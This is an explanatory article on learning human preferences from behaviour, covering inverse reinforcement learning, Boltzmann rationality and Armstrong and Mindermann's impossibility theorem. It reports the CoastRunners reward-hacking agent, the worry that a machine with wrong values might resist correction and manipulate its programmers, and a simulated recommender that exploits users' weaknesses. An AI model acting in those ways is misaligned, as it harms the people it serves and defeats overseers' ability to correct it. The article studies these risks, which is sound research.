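# Does learning human preferences from behaviour require a theory of action and a theory of mind?

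## Learning what people want by watching what they do

Preference learning is the branch of AI research in which a machine infers what people want from evidence about them, instead of receiving its goals from a programmer. The evidence can be a rating, an answer to a question, or ordinary conduct, such as the road a driver takes or the can a shopper puts in the basket. Economists have long estimated people's tastes from their choices in much the same way. AI researchers are interested in preference learning as a possible way to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people would want.

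What a person does depends on what she wants, what she believes, which options she has and how well she thinks them through. Anyone who infers her wants from her actions therefore makes assumptions about the other factors, if only crude ones. Researchers disagree about how detailed these assumptions need to be and where a machine would get them.

### Why not write the goals down

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a machine towards a goal, starts from a reward function, which gives each situation or act a number that is higher for what the designer wants more. The program tries different actions and learns to favour those that lead to a higher total. In chess the function is easy to state (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), and programs that learned from it by playing against themselves now beat the best human players. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice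 and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, where there is no obvious reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose driving as an example because a driver trades off several things at once, and it is hard to specify exactly how much each should count.

A reward function that someone writes down may have loopholes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. They expect such failures to become more frequent and more serious as systems perform harder tasks, and do so too fast for constant supervision.

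Imitation learning skips the reward function and has the machine copy people. The program sees pairs of situations and human actions and learns to produce the same action in the same situation, without assuming that the action was a good one. But copying gives little guidance in new situations, and the program will not normally outdo the people it copies. These limits make it appealing to recover the reward function behind the behaviour, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out as a formal problem. The paper calls the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). A machine that knows how a driver weighs time against risk can plan a route through a town the driver has never visited.

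Economists estimate preferences for a similar reason, to predict what people would do in conditions the data don't cover. Denmark has for decades put one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so there is almost no data on how Danes would buy cars under a low one. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated car buyers' preferences under the high tax and then computed what the same buyers would do under other rates. Their largest example from machine learning comes from Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported routes 16 to 24% better by their measure of quality. Route choice is a relatively easy case because the map fixes the available roads and most travellers know roughly where those roads go.

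The computer scientist Stuart Russell generalises this idea in his book *Human Compatible*, which proposes three principles for beneficial machines. The essay *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead* lists them: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

### What goes into the inference

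The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of situations, called states, a list of actions available in each state, and probabilities for which state follows each action. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count relative to present ones, and the reward function assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A policy fully describes a person's behaviour by giving the probability that they take each action in each state.

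Researchers use the reward function to compute the value of an action, written Q, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what it leads to. Reinforcement learning starts with rewards and looks for a policy that collects as much as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a policy, or a sample of someone's behaviour, and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

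In one common version, the researcher first picks features that might matter to the person, such as minutes, hills and tolls for a traveller, and defines the reward as a weighted sum of them. The program starts with a guess at the weights and computes how a traveller with those weights would behave. It compares the simulated traveller's total minutes, hills and tolls with the real traveller's, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats until the totals match. Rawat and Rust show that this procedure gives the same answer as choosing the weights that make the observed trips most probable.

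The inferred weights need not be the traveller's own, because many reward functions fit the same policy. Rawat and Rust give a trivial example in which the reward of each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This function always reproduces the observed behaviour perfectly, but it can predict wrongly once the environment changes. Every IRL method therefore adds a principle for choosing among the candidate functions.

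Inferring rewards from behaviour also requires an account of how rewards turn into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the planner, and it includes the person's rationality, biases and errors. Ng and Russell's original formulation assumed optimal behaviour, but people make mistakes, so most later work assumes a noisy planner instead.

### The Boltzmann formula

The usual noisy planner is Boltzmann rationality, on which a person takes better options more often but not always:

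P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and Q(a) is the value of that action to her. The function exp raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets, which keeps every term positive and makes the odds between two options depend on the difference in their values. The sum Σ runs over every available action a′, so that the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably she picks what is better for her. Suppose she has two options, and one is worth one unit more than the other. With β at 0 she picks at random. With β at 1 she takes the better option 73% of the time, and with β at 3 about 95%. As β grows without limit, this share approaches 100%.

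The predicted behaviour depends only on the product of β and the Q values, so doubling every Q and halving β does not change it. Choices alone therefore cannot reveal whether someone cares mildly and chooses carefully or cares a lot and chooses carelessly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward function, meaning a case where the values are already known.

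The formula has several justifications, which describe different kinds of decision-maker. Economists derive it from a person who always picks the best option for reasons that an observer can only partly see. If the hidden part follows a particular bell-like distribution, her choices look like Boltzmann choices. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives it from a person who settles for a good enough result, with no further assumption about how she chooses. According to Rawat and Rust, an early Bayesian version of IRL treats the randomness as error. Which account is true hardly matters for predicting a person's next choice, but it matters a great deal for helping her, because a machine should respect her hidden reasons and correct for her errors.

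According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the formula is still the standard model of human decisions, and standard approaches hold β fixed. The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of its answers. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β was particularly damaging to the inferred rewards, but also that a noisy model with a learned β can approximate many systematic biases. Armstrong and Mindermann are less optimistic, because people make systematic errors, and a learner that expects random noise mistakes a repeated error for a preference.

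### Ben and the anchovies

An example in the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) shows what the planner contributes. Ben picks a can of anchovies from a store shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may equally want tuna and believe that the can contains tuna.

Numbers make the difficulty easier to see. Suppose that a machine knows enough about Ben to think it only 10% likely that he prefers anchovies, and 90% likely that he prefers tuna. Suppose also that an anchovy-lover takes anchovies 95% of the time and that a tuna-lover takes them by mistake 5% of the time, which is about what the Boltzmann formula gives with β at 3 and a gap of one unit. Ben takes anchovies. Bayes' rule weighs each explanation by its prior probability times the probability it gave to the act:

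- prefers anchovies: 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095
- prefers tuna: 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045

The probability that Ben prefers anchovies is now 0.095 / 0.140, or about 68%, although this preference was unlikely before we observed the single can.

Now suppose a clerk has mislabelled the shelf, and about half the cans marked as tuna hold anchovies. Someone who wants anchovies still gets them as often as before. A tuna-lover who reads and trusts the labels comes away with anchovies about half the time, so the tuna-lover's line becomes 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. The probability that Ben prefers anchovies is then 0.095 / 0.545, or about 17%. Ben made the same movement and left with the same can, so the estimate changed only because of what the machine assumes a tuna-lover in that shop would have believed. If the machine kept the 5% figure for this shop, it would conclude that Ben probably likes anchovies, and might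 order more for him.

Watching someone for longer helps less than one might hope. If Ben takes anchovies on a second visit, the probability that he wants them rises to 98% in the orderly shop but only 29% in the mislabelled one. Even these figures assume that the two visits are independent. If he misreads the same brand in the same way each time, the second visit adds almost no evidence, and whether he does is again a question about his beliefs.

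Standard methods often assume what people believe. The usual assumption, which Rawat and Rust call rational expectations, is that people's beliefs about what will follow from their actions match the real probabilities. Ben in the mislabelled shop violates this assumption. When it is clear what people want, researchers can instead infer their beliefs from their behaviour. One study assumed that professional tennis servers want to win the game and estimated their beliefs about where to serve. Ben's case is harder because both his taste and his belief are unknown, and researchers must infer both from one act.

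### Theory of mind and theory of action

The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind". They wrote that an individual has one if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because the system of inferences can be used to predict behaviour. Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, who watched videotapes of a man struggling to reach bananas and then chose between photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. They proposed that she did so by attributing a purpose and some knowledge to him, but granted that this experiment could not by itself rule out other explanations. They set aside whether her theory was accurate or complete. They also described a reduced form, which attributes purposes but draws no conclusions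 about what the other individual knows. A learner that infers a person's rewards and assumes that the person's beliefs are correct has something close to this. In what follows, "theory of mind" means the capacity, or the model, used to explain and predict behaviour through beliefs, desires and intentions. It need not be a set of explicit statements, and some psychologists think that people explain and predict behaviour largely by simulating others with their own minds.

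A theory of action is an account of what makes something a person's action, which action it is, and what the person could have done instead. Wittgenstein noted that whenever someone raises an arm, the arm goes up, and asked what remains of the action once we subtract that movement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, the most widespread answer comes from Donald Davidson, who held that a bodily movement is an action when a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it, both explains and causes the movement under some description. The same movement can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Someone who flips a switch on purpose may unintentionally alert a burglar, and Ben intentionally takes a can but unintentionally takes anchovies, because he thinks they are tuna. Philosophers dispute nearly every part of this account, but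 a preference learner has to settle on some version of it, because the Boltzmann formula sums over a list of alternatives that someone has to write. If the shop has run out of tuna, a can of anchovies in Ben's basket is much weaker evidence of what he likes.

### Three senses of "requires"

The question of whether preference learning requires a theory of mind and a theory of action combines up to three questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

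If "theory" means *assumption*, inferring preferences from behaviour requires assumptions about minds and actions. The anchovies example comes close to settling this for any method that ends in a claim about what Ben wants, because Bayes' rule can't be applied without some figure for how often a tuna-lover takes anchovies. The assumption can be very simple, and it can go unnoticed when it is a default setting for β.

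In the sense of *capacity*, the machine itself must be able to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions, and to revise those attributions as the evidence changes, however it acquired the ability. A program that applies the Boltzmann formula with a fixed β rests on an assumption about minds but has almost none of this capacity. A program that noticed the wrong labels, worked out how Ben would have interpreted them and raised the mistake rate accordingly would have a good deal of it.

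Requiring a theory in the sense of *construction* means that people must deliberately build it in. This does not obviously follow from a machine needing the capacity. Children come to understand around the age of four that another person can hold a false belief, and nobody designs that ability, though evolution may have contributed to it. Whether a machine could learn it from data in a comparable way is an empirical question.

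There are four answers to these questions. The first is that people must deliberately give the machine a human theory of mind. Its supporters cite Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour does not determine a person's reward function, even with a preference for simple explanations. The second comes from researchers who work on inverse planning, which infers a person's beliefs and goals by asking which of them would lead a roughly rational planner to act as the person did. They think such a model is enough theory of mind, and de Font-Reaulx would extend it so that a machine can infer some wants from others. A third group expects machines to acquire the capacity through general learning from large amounts of human data, without anyone specifying it. The fourth answer is that a machine can make good use of people's choices without attributing mental states to them at all, much as imitation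 learning already does.

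## The view that a machine must be given a human theory of mind

The main advocate of giving machines a human theory of mind is Stuart Armstrong, who developed the idea at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He starts from the claim that an AI cannot infer what people want from what they do unless it has such a theory. People have one by instinct but can't easily put it into words. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that the abilities people exercise without effort are often the hardest to program, and Armstrong expects theory of mind to be one of these. He concludes that it will be very hard to implant in a machine and that people will have to do it deliberately. (Nobody can spell out how to recognise a cat either, and machines learned that from examples, a comparison on which the third view relies.)

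Armstrong would look for the theory in the way people privately rate imagined actions and events as better or worse, for themselves and for others. A machine that had mastered this would still have to deal with people's preferences about their own preferences. A smoker, for example, may wish she did not want cigarettes. Such wishes conflict and change, and they give little guidance about the strange worlds that advanced AI could create. Armstrong accepts that any method of reconciling them will be contentious, and he wants to write one down so others can criticise it.

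This view depends on the claim that behaviour alone is not enough to reveal a person's preferences. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann set out to prove that claim in their paper on Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation.

### Many wants fit one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows a person's whole policy, written π, so watching him for longer cannot teach it anything more. It still has to split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, so it also determines how he would behave if he wanted something else. A pair of planner and reward function fits the person if

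p(R) = π

In words, the planner, given those preferences, produces exactly the behaviour that the machine knows about.

Suppose Ben passes a bakery on his way home. On weekdays he walks past, and on Saturdays he buys a cake. If these are the only two situations in his life, and buying and walking past are his only two actions, this is his whole policy. Ignoring ties and how strong his preferences are, he could have four sets of preferences, because in each situation he would rather either buy or walk past. The table matches each set with a planner that takes either the better or the worse option in each situation.

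| Weekday preference | Saturday preference | How Ben must be planning | An everyday reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| walk past | buy | takes the better option both times | He enjoys cake as a weekly treat |
| walk past | walk past | takes the worse option on Saturdays | He is trying to give up cake and weakens at the weekend |
| buy | buy | takes the worse option on weekdays | He would like cake every day but walks past lost in thought |
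| buy | walk past | takes the worse option both times | He always does the opposite of what he wants |

All four readings predict exactly what Ben does. An acquaintance might seriously believe any of the first three, and a helpful machine would act differently on each. It would not interfere if the cake is a weekly treat, would steer Ben past the bakery on Saturdays if he is struggling to diet, and would remind him to stop there on weekdays if he loves cake but is absent-minded.

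These are only the simplest planners. A planner can be any function that assigns one of the four possible policies to each of the four reward functions, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners and 1,024 pairs of planner and reward function. To fit Ben, a planner must return his policy for the preferences in question but can return any policy for the other three reward functions, which leaves 4³ = 64 planners for each set of preferences. A machine that initially treated all the pairs as equally likely would therefore still give each of the four sets of preferences a probability of 25% after observing Ben.

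Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises this. For every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the policy. They distinguish this ambiguity from two older ones in inverse reinforcement learning. One is harmless, since adding a constant to every reward or doubling them all leaves the order of preference unchanged. The other arises when a person is observed in too few environments, and observing them in more can resolve it. More environments need not help when the person's rationality is unknown. Economists have a related difficulty even when they assume rational choice. Rawat and Rust show that a policy does not jointly determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor unless the researcher restricts at least some of them.

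To measure how badly a machine could go wrong, Armstrong and Mindermann use regret, the difference between the value that the best policy would have achieved for the person and the value that the machine's policy achieves. They take over a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

π is the machine's policy. The left side is the most the machine could lose by following π, whatever the true preferences are, and the right side is half of the largest loss that any policy could suffer under any preferences. Suppose the machine must decide for Ben on a Saturday whether to buy the cake, and rewards run from −1 to 1. If it always buys the cake and he would much rather not have it, it loses 2, the difference between the best and the worst result. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward is 0 whatever he wants, so its expected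 loss is 1. No strategy can guarantee a smaller expected loss. NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published the reviewers' reports alongside it. One reviewer thought that this part added little to Everitt's result and advised giving more weight to the argument about simplicity.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The first theorem matters even if a machine prefers simple explanations, which is how scientists deal with the absurd hypotheses that fit almost any data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They describe three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any fitting pair can be.

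- The indifferent planner with zero reward: the person wants nothing at all, and the planner always returns the same policy.
- The greedy planner with a reward for conformity: the planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the person gets 1 for doing what he in fact does and 0 for anything else.
- The anti-greedy planner with the opposite reward: the planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the person gets −1 for doing what he in fact does and 0 for anything else.

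In Ben's tiny world, the greedy pair matches the sensible reading, in which he enjoys a weekly treat. Over a whole life the two differ, because the greedy pair implies that whenever Ben takes a wrong turn or forgets a birthday, he wants to. Under the indifferent planner he acts purely from habit, and under the anti-greedy planner he detests everything he does.

These absurd pairs are nearly as simple as any pair that fits. Applying p to R produces the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A programmer can build each absurd pair from the policy with a few short instructions, such as "ignore the input" or "give 1 if the action matches", so none is much more complex than the policy. If the shortest program for a person's policy took a million bits and each instruction took a hundred, the absurd pairs would be within a few hundred bits of the simplest pair that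 fits.

Ruling out these three would not be enough, because every sensible pair (p, R) has an opposite, (−p, −R), that yields the same policy. The reward function −R penalises everything the person values, but the planner −p reverses the reward function again before acting, so the two reversals cancel. The opposite pair is more complex by only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

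Even a small difference in complexity can matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a mirror image that took ten more bits to write would be 1,024 times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann count two pairs as comparable if their complexities differ by no more than a chosen constant, and a constant that is tiny compared with a million bits can still allow large odds between them. A machine might then favour the right sign, but only because minus signs happened to take more bits to write in the programming language used.

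Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann considered measures that also count running time, but the indifferent planner still does well because it is as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because one half of each absurd pair is trivial. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would not rule out every absurd pair, because a pair could make Ben a man of habit in some situations and a greedy planner in others.

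### The unproved step

These results hold only for what the paper calls reasonable programming languages, in which the instructions assumed to be short are in fact short. One could design a language that encodes the sensible pair as a single character and makes all the others long, and no accepted definition excludes such languages. Rohin Shah, who republished Armstrong's earlier version of the argument, added that the proof does not clearly extend to regularisation, the methods machine learning uses to favour simpler models. He still took the proof as a sign that regularisation would fail too.

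A larger gap is that the proofs place the absurd pairs near the minimum but do not show that the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgements about what a person wants and where he errs, lies above it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it does, for three reasons. First, the sensible pair has to record how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of irrationality would have to include such details. Second, the sensible pair depends on judgements of rationality that vary from person to person. Third, thinkers have long looked for a simple recipe for separating wants from errors without finding one.

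One critic replied that similar reasons would count against finding the laws of physics. Physicists split events into initial conditions and laws, and one could always put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and have the laws do nothing. The critic added that a very complex thing can still be the simplest way to produce something else. If Ben's behaviour really comes from something like preferences and planning, the shortest program for his policy would contain the sensible pair. A search for simple explanations would then find that pair before the absurd ones, which would have to be built out of it.

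Armstrong answered that there would then have to be a simple way to compute a person's biases from his policy, and nobody has found one. This is weak evidence, because a short program can exist without anybody knowing it. His other answer, that the mirror image remains, is stronger, though it too depends on the few bits that a minus sign adds. A physicist who only wants to predict events can use any split that gives the right predictions, and so can a machine that only wants to predict Ben. But the comparison with physics fails for a machine that acts on Ben's behalf. It will pursue whatever it puts on the reward side, so the split matters even when the predictions agree. The critic accepted that the simplest program for human behaviour would probably not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function, and that people would have to debate which of its parts the machine should serve.

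The NeurIPS reviewers were divided about this step in the submitted version. One called the assumption strong and unjustified but raised the paper's score after reading the reply. Another objected that the paper contained no experiments with people and that existing methods perform well enough despite the ambiguity. The point about existing methods is fair for route planning, where travellers mostly want to arrive quickly.

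### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about people's preferences or rationality that it cannot get from observation. If we assume that Ben does not always act against his wishes, we can rule out the last row of the table. If we assume that he is telling the truth when he says he is trying to give up cake, we can select the second row. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare such assumptions to the labels on training examples, which a program needs to identify the categories. Some seem too obvious to mention, such as that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Gorman and Armstrong think that when programmers correct an "obvious" error, they often add such assumptions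 without noticing.

Asking Ben what he prefers does not remove the problem, because the policy covers everything he does, including how he answers questions, and a machine that doubted his sincerity would treat his answer as one more act to explain. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves the general point. If two possible worlds produce exactly the same record of a person but she prefers different actions in each, any procedure that uses only the record behaves identically in both. Its chances of choosing correctly in the two worlds add up to at most one, so in at least one of them it is wrong half the time or more, however long the record grows. The proof does not apply if the person can reliably declare her preferences, if the machine can intervene and see what changes, or if there are good grounds to exclude one of the worlds. However, someone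 has to assume that her declarations are reliable or establish this in another way.

Researchers can also get round the theorem by calibrating on cases where the preferences are known, as estimating β already requires. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and describes work in which researchers estimate people's planners from tasks with known rewards. One group estimated drivers' expertise by relying on the fact that hitting obstacles is undesirable. Similarly, if we knew what Ben wanted on Saturdays, we would know whether his Saturday purchase was a lapse. The method still rests on two normative assumptions, though both are much more modest than a full theory of mind. It assumes that people really want what they are told to want in the task, and that they plan in the same way when nobody has set them a task.

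A machine can learn more about a person's preferences if it assumes more about how she acts. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a machine that observes a person who is still learning to act well. If the machine assumes only that her average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero over time, it can learn which action she prefers in each situation but, in general, nothing else about her preferences. If it assumes that she follows the Boltzmann formula, it can estimate her whole reward function within a known margin of error. But following the formula perfectly requires perfect estimates of how good each action is, which real people do not have.

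Others have tried to define agency in a way that excludes the absurd pairs. *Agents and Devices* (2018) compares describing a system by a goal with describing it as a mechanism. A stone's fall is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground, because the wish would not explain the stone's curved path. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. Described as a mechanism, the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but its goal of winning at Go takes a few words to state.

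By this standard the absurd pairs are poor descriptions. A Ben who wants nothing and follows a fixed list is just a mechanism, and a reward for doing whatever he does is as long as the list. But the comparison works only with a fixed idea of how an agent pursues a goal. If the possible planners included contrary ones, a system that always loses at Go could be a superb player who hates winning. Excluding contrary planners is sensible, but it is a normative assumption about rationality.

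Work on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, gives further reason for caution. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) models a system as if it were trying to maximise the probability of some goal event. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) considers only outward behaviour and finds that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. It also questions whether behaviour could, even in principle, distinguish agents from everything else.

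The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people often agree about who is angry or who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. So the theorem supports the view that preference learning requires a theory of mind in the sense of an assumption, but it does not show that engineers have to write that assumption into the machine.

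### Looking inside Alice

The paper's last appendix suggests one candidate for a normative assumption. Alice is playing poker against Bob and must choose between calling (matching his bet and comparing cards) and folding (giving up the hand). She holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat it only with the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and call because she expects to win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, and call because she expects to lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

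Armstrong and Mindermann then imagine reading the program that Alice runs. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half. Both versions call, but the first looks like a program for making money and the second like a program for losing it to Bob. The normative assumption is that preferences lie in a mind's internal workings, and that its parts mean what they seem to mean. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might represent something else, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

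Without that assumption, even full access to a machine's program would not be enough to identify its preferences. Armstrong describes a machine whose complete program is to press one button until somebody flips a switch, then press another until somebody flips the switch back. One can say that it wants to press the first button and that the switch overrides its will, like forced brain surgery. One can also say that it always wanted to press the second button and the switch sets it free, or that it is rational throughout and the switch changes what it enjoys.

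In a follow-up essay, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He proposes extracting the assumptions people already use to interpret each other, so that one set of assumptions would serve for everyone. A commenter objected that those assumptions are themselves hidden in human behaviour and are exactly as hard to identify as preferences. Armstrong agreed, but he thinks both tasks are possible if one looks inside the brain for people's models of a situation and the labels of "better" and "worse" they attach to them. The commenter replied that this still leaves choices to make. If I imagine what you want, my brain contains your labels as well as mine, and the machine needs some way to tell them apart. The commenter also expected most neuroscientists to doubt that they could do this within ten years, but still called it the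 most promising approach to learning values at the time.

### How many assumptions

The theorem gives no estimate of how many normative assumptions a machine needs. It might need only a few, or thousands. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario.

In the optimistic case, people label a few examples. They tell the machine that a certain case of anchoring (the effect in the experiment with social security numbers) is a bias, or that people are at least weakly rational. The machine uses these labels to form rough categories of preference, belief and bias. With those categories, it can begin to interpret psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels as information about minds, and it learns the rest by reading them.

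In the pessimistic scenario, the categories do not separate so cleanly. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste, while other biases, such as hindsight or racial bias, have little in common with it or with each other. A machine given a few labelled examples would then learn categories that fit those examples but fail on other cases. Reading would not correct these errors, because the machine would treat a psychology paper as more behaviour to predict, not as a guide to telling a want from a mistake. Armstrong illustrates this circularity with Herodotus's remark that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. A human reader would check whether the quotation is genuine, ask what Herodotus had lived through and allow for exaggeration, and would already be using a theory of mind to do so.

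Some readers thought a few natural assumptions would be enough. One pointed out that if he picks up a knife in the kitchen and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, we can dismiss the idea that he is indifferent or always acts against his wishes. Armstrong replied that excluding any particular reward function is easy, but that a great many remain, some of them simpler than the right one. The reader then suggested scoring many pairs against a large collection of human actions and penalising complexity on both sides. Armstrong doubted that such constraints would still work once written out in detail, and neither had a test to settle the question. In a reply to Armstrong's 2020 essay, Sammy Martin suggested using the gap between what people do and what they approve of. If Ben buys the cake on Saturday and disapproves of having bought it, the purchase looks like a lapse. This assumes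 only that approval and action have different biases, which is probably true of many people but clearly not of everyone.

### An alien learns about people

Armstrong tried to show in a thought experiment how a capable learner could go wrong and stay wrong. An alien, also called Alice, comes to study humans. She notices that people say different things in public than in private, and when they are emotional than when they are calm. Among her own species, authentic statements are those made in public and under strong emotion, and she assumes the same is true of humans.

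She finds plenty of support for this. People praise the powerful in public and mock them in private. Because people also defer to the powerful, she concludes that the praise is sincere and the mockery is a kind of social ritual. Some people write calmly that strong emotion is authentic, and she takes this as an honest remark in an otherwise unreliable way of speaking. Emotional outbursts contradict each other, but so do calm remarks, and her theory has explanations for both kinds of contradiction.

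Correcting her is difficult. Our instinct would be to take her aside and explain the matter calmly, but she discounts calm private speech. She might even agree, because she believes that calm private conversation is for polite agreement. If we made the same point in an emotional public speech instead, it would sound forced, and other people would be making contrary speeches at the same time. Armstrong's example is about how far a learner can get in practice when a mistaken assumption also determines what counts as evidence against it. He does not claim that an alien theory of mind is impossible to learn.

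Several readers thought Alice was too sure of herself. They argued that a careful learner would notice that its interpretation rests on an untested assumption and would keep some doubt about it. Armstrong answered that Alice's predictions of human behaviour might be excellent, perhaps better than ours, so nothing in her record would prompt the doubt. She would need to be uncertain about how to interpret behaviour as well as about what people will do next. It is reasonable to require this of a machine, but the uncertainty has to be designed or learned, like any other part of its theory of mind.

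Another reader proposed an experiment in which Alice picks facts that people have a motive to lie about and checks whether their public or private statements are more often true. This would work for facts, and it might well reduce her confidence in public statements. It would be less decisive about wants, because there is no separate record of what a person wants to compare the statements with. Armstrong pointed out that the psychologists who devise such tests begin with roughly the same theory of mind as everybody else.

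Another reader rejected the example's premise that calm, private speech is closer to our real values. People sometimes say things in distress that they do not mean, but strong emotion also helps some people say what they would otherwise hold back. If people disagree about this, it is not clear which theory Alice should have learned. One reader attributed Alice's trouble to a bad built-in template for interpreting people, and the remedy would be a better template or a method that does not depend on one. Armstrong proposes a version of the first remedy.

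### Learning people's errors first

Some normative assumptions could make a machine more dangerous before they make it useful. Gorman and Armstrong point out that a machine that knows a person's biases can exploit them without offering anything of value in return, whereas one that knows only the person's preferences has to offer something the person wants. So they advise against learning people's biases first and then working back from behaviour to values, even though that order seems natural.

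Their illustration is a simulated recommendation system that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that exploit weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The user has a matching set of ten numbers, and the probability that he watches to the end is

e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and his preferences and Δ_p the distance between the video and his weaknesses. The closer the match on either count, the more likely he is to keep watching. He benefits only from the match with his preferences. His reward for watching is 10 − 100Δ_R², on a scale where doing something else instead counts as zero.

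Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users. A system with full information about the user, designed to keep him watching, did so about 77% of the time but gave him a reward of about −2.4. One with the same information that always chose the video he would like best kept him watching only about 46% of the time but gave him a reward of about +3. Of the systems designed to keep him watching, the one given only his preferences did the least harm at first and became more harmful as it learned his weaknesses. The one given only his weaknesses at first exploited them as much as it could, then improved a little as it learned his preferences.

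The simulation is not evidence of how large the danger is in practice, because its designers assumed that weaknesses affect what the user watches as strongly as preferences do and contribute nothing to the user's welfare. But it does make the mechanism clear, since the two systems with complete knowledge differed only in their aims, and knowledge of human weaknesses did harm only where the aim was wrong. Gorman and Armstrong are most worried about the period of development, when programmers are still trying out normative assumptions and correcting them. A machine that could already predict people well but did not yet have the right values might resist correction, and would know how to manipulate the programmers.

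Getting the preferences right would not remove every danger of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that if a person is irrational, a machine maximising his true reward function can do better by taking over his decisions than by leaving them to him. For the Ben who is trying to give up cake, the best result may be that he can no longer choose to enter the bakery. They note that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, so nothing in it counts against doing this to him.

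## The view that a model of rational planning is theory of mind enough

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that nobody can infer wants from behaviour without assuming something about how people plan. The cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe, Joshua Tenenbaum and Julian Jara-Ettinger think that people all make roughly the same assumption and that it is simple enough to write down. In the account of inverse planning they developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an observer expects other people to form sensible beliefs from what they see and to pursue what they want efficiently, and works back from their actions to the beliefs and wants behind them.

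If people understand each other in this way, a machine could do the same with a planner, Bayes' rule and some prior probabilities for what people want and believe. Engineers would still have to build the planner, so on this view, as on Armstrong's, somebody must supply a theory of mind. But they would have to supply less than Armstrong thinks, because most of the particular judgements people make about each other would follow from a few general principles and nobody would have to enter them one at a time.

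### Inferring beliefs and desires together

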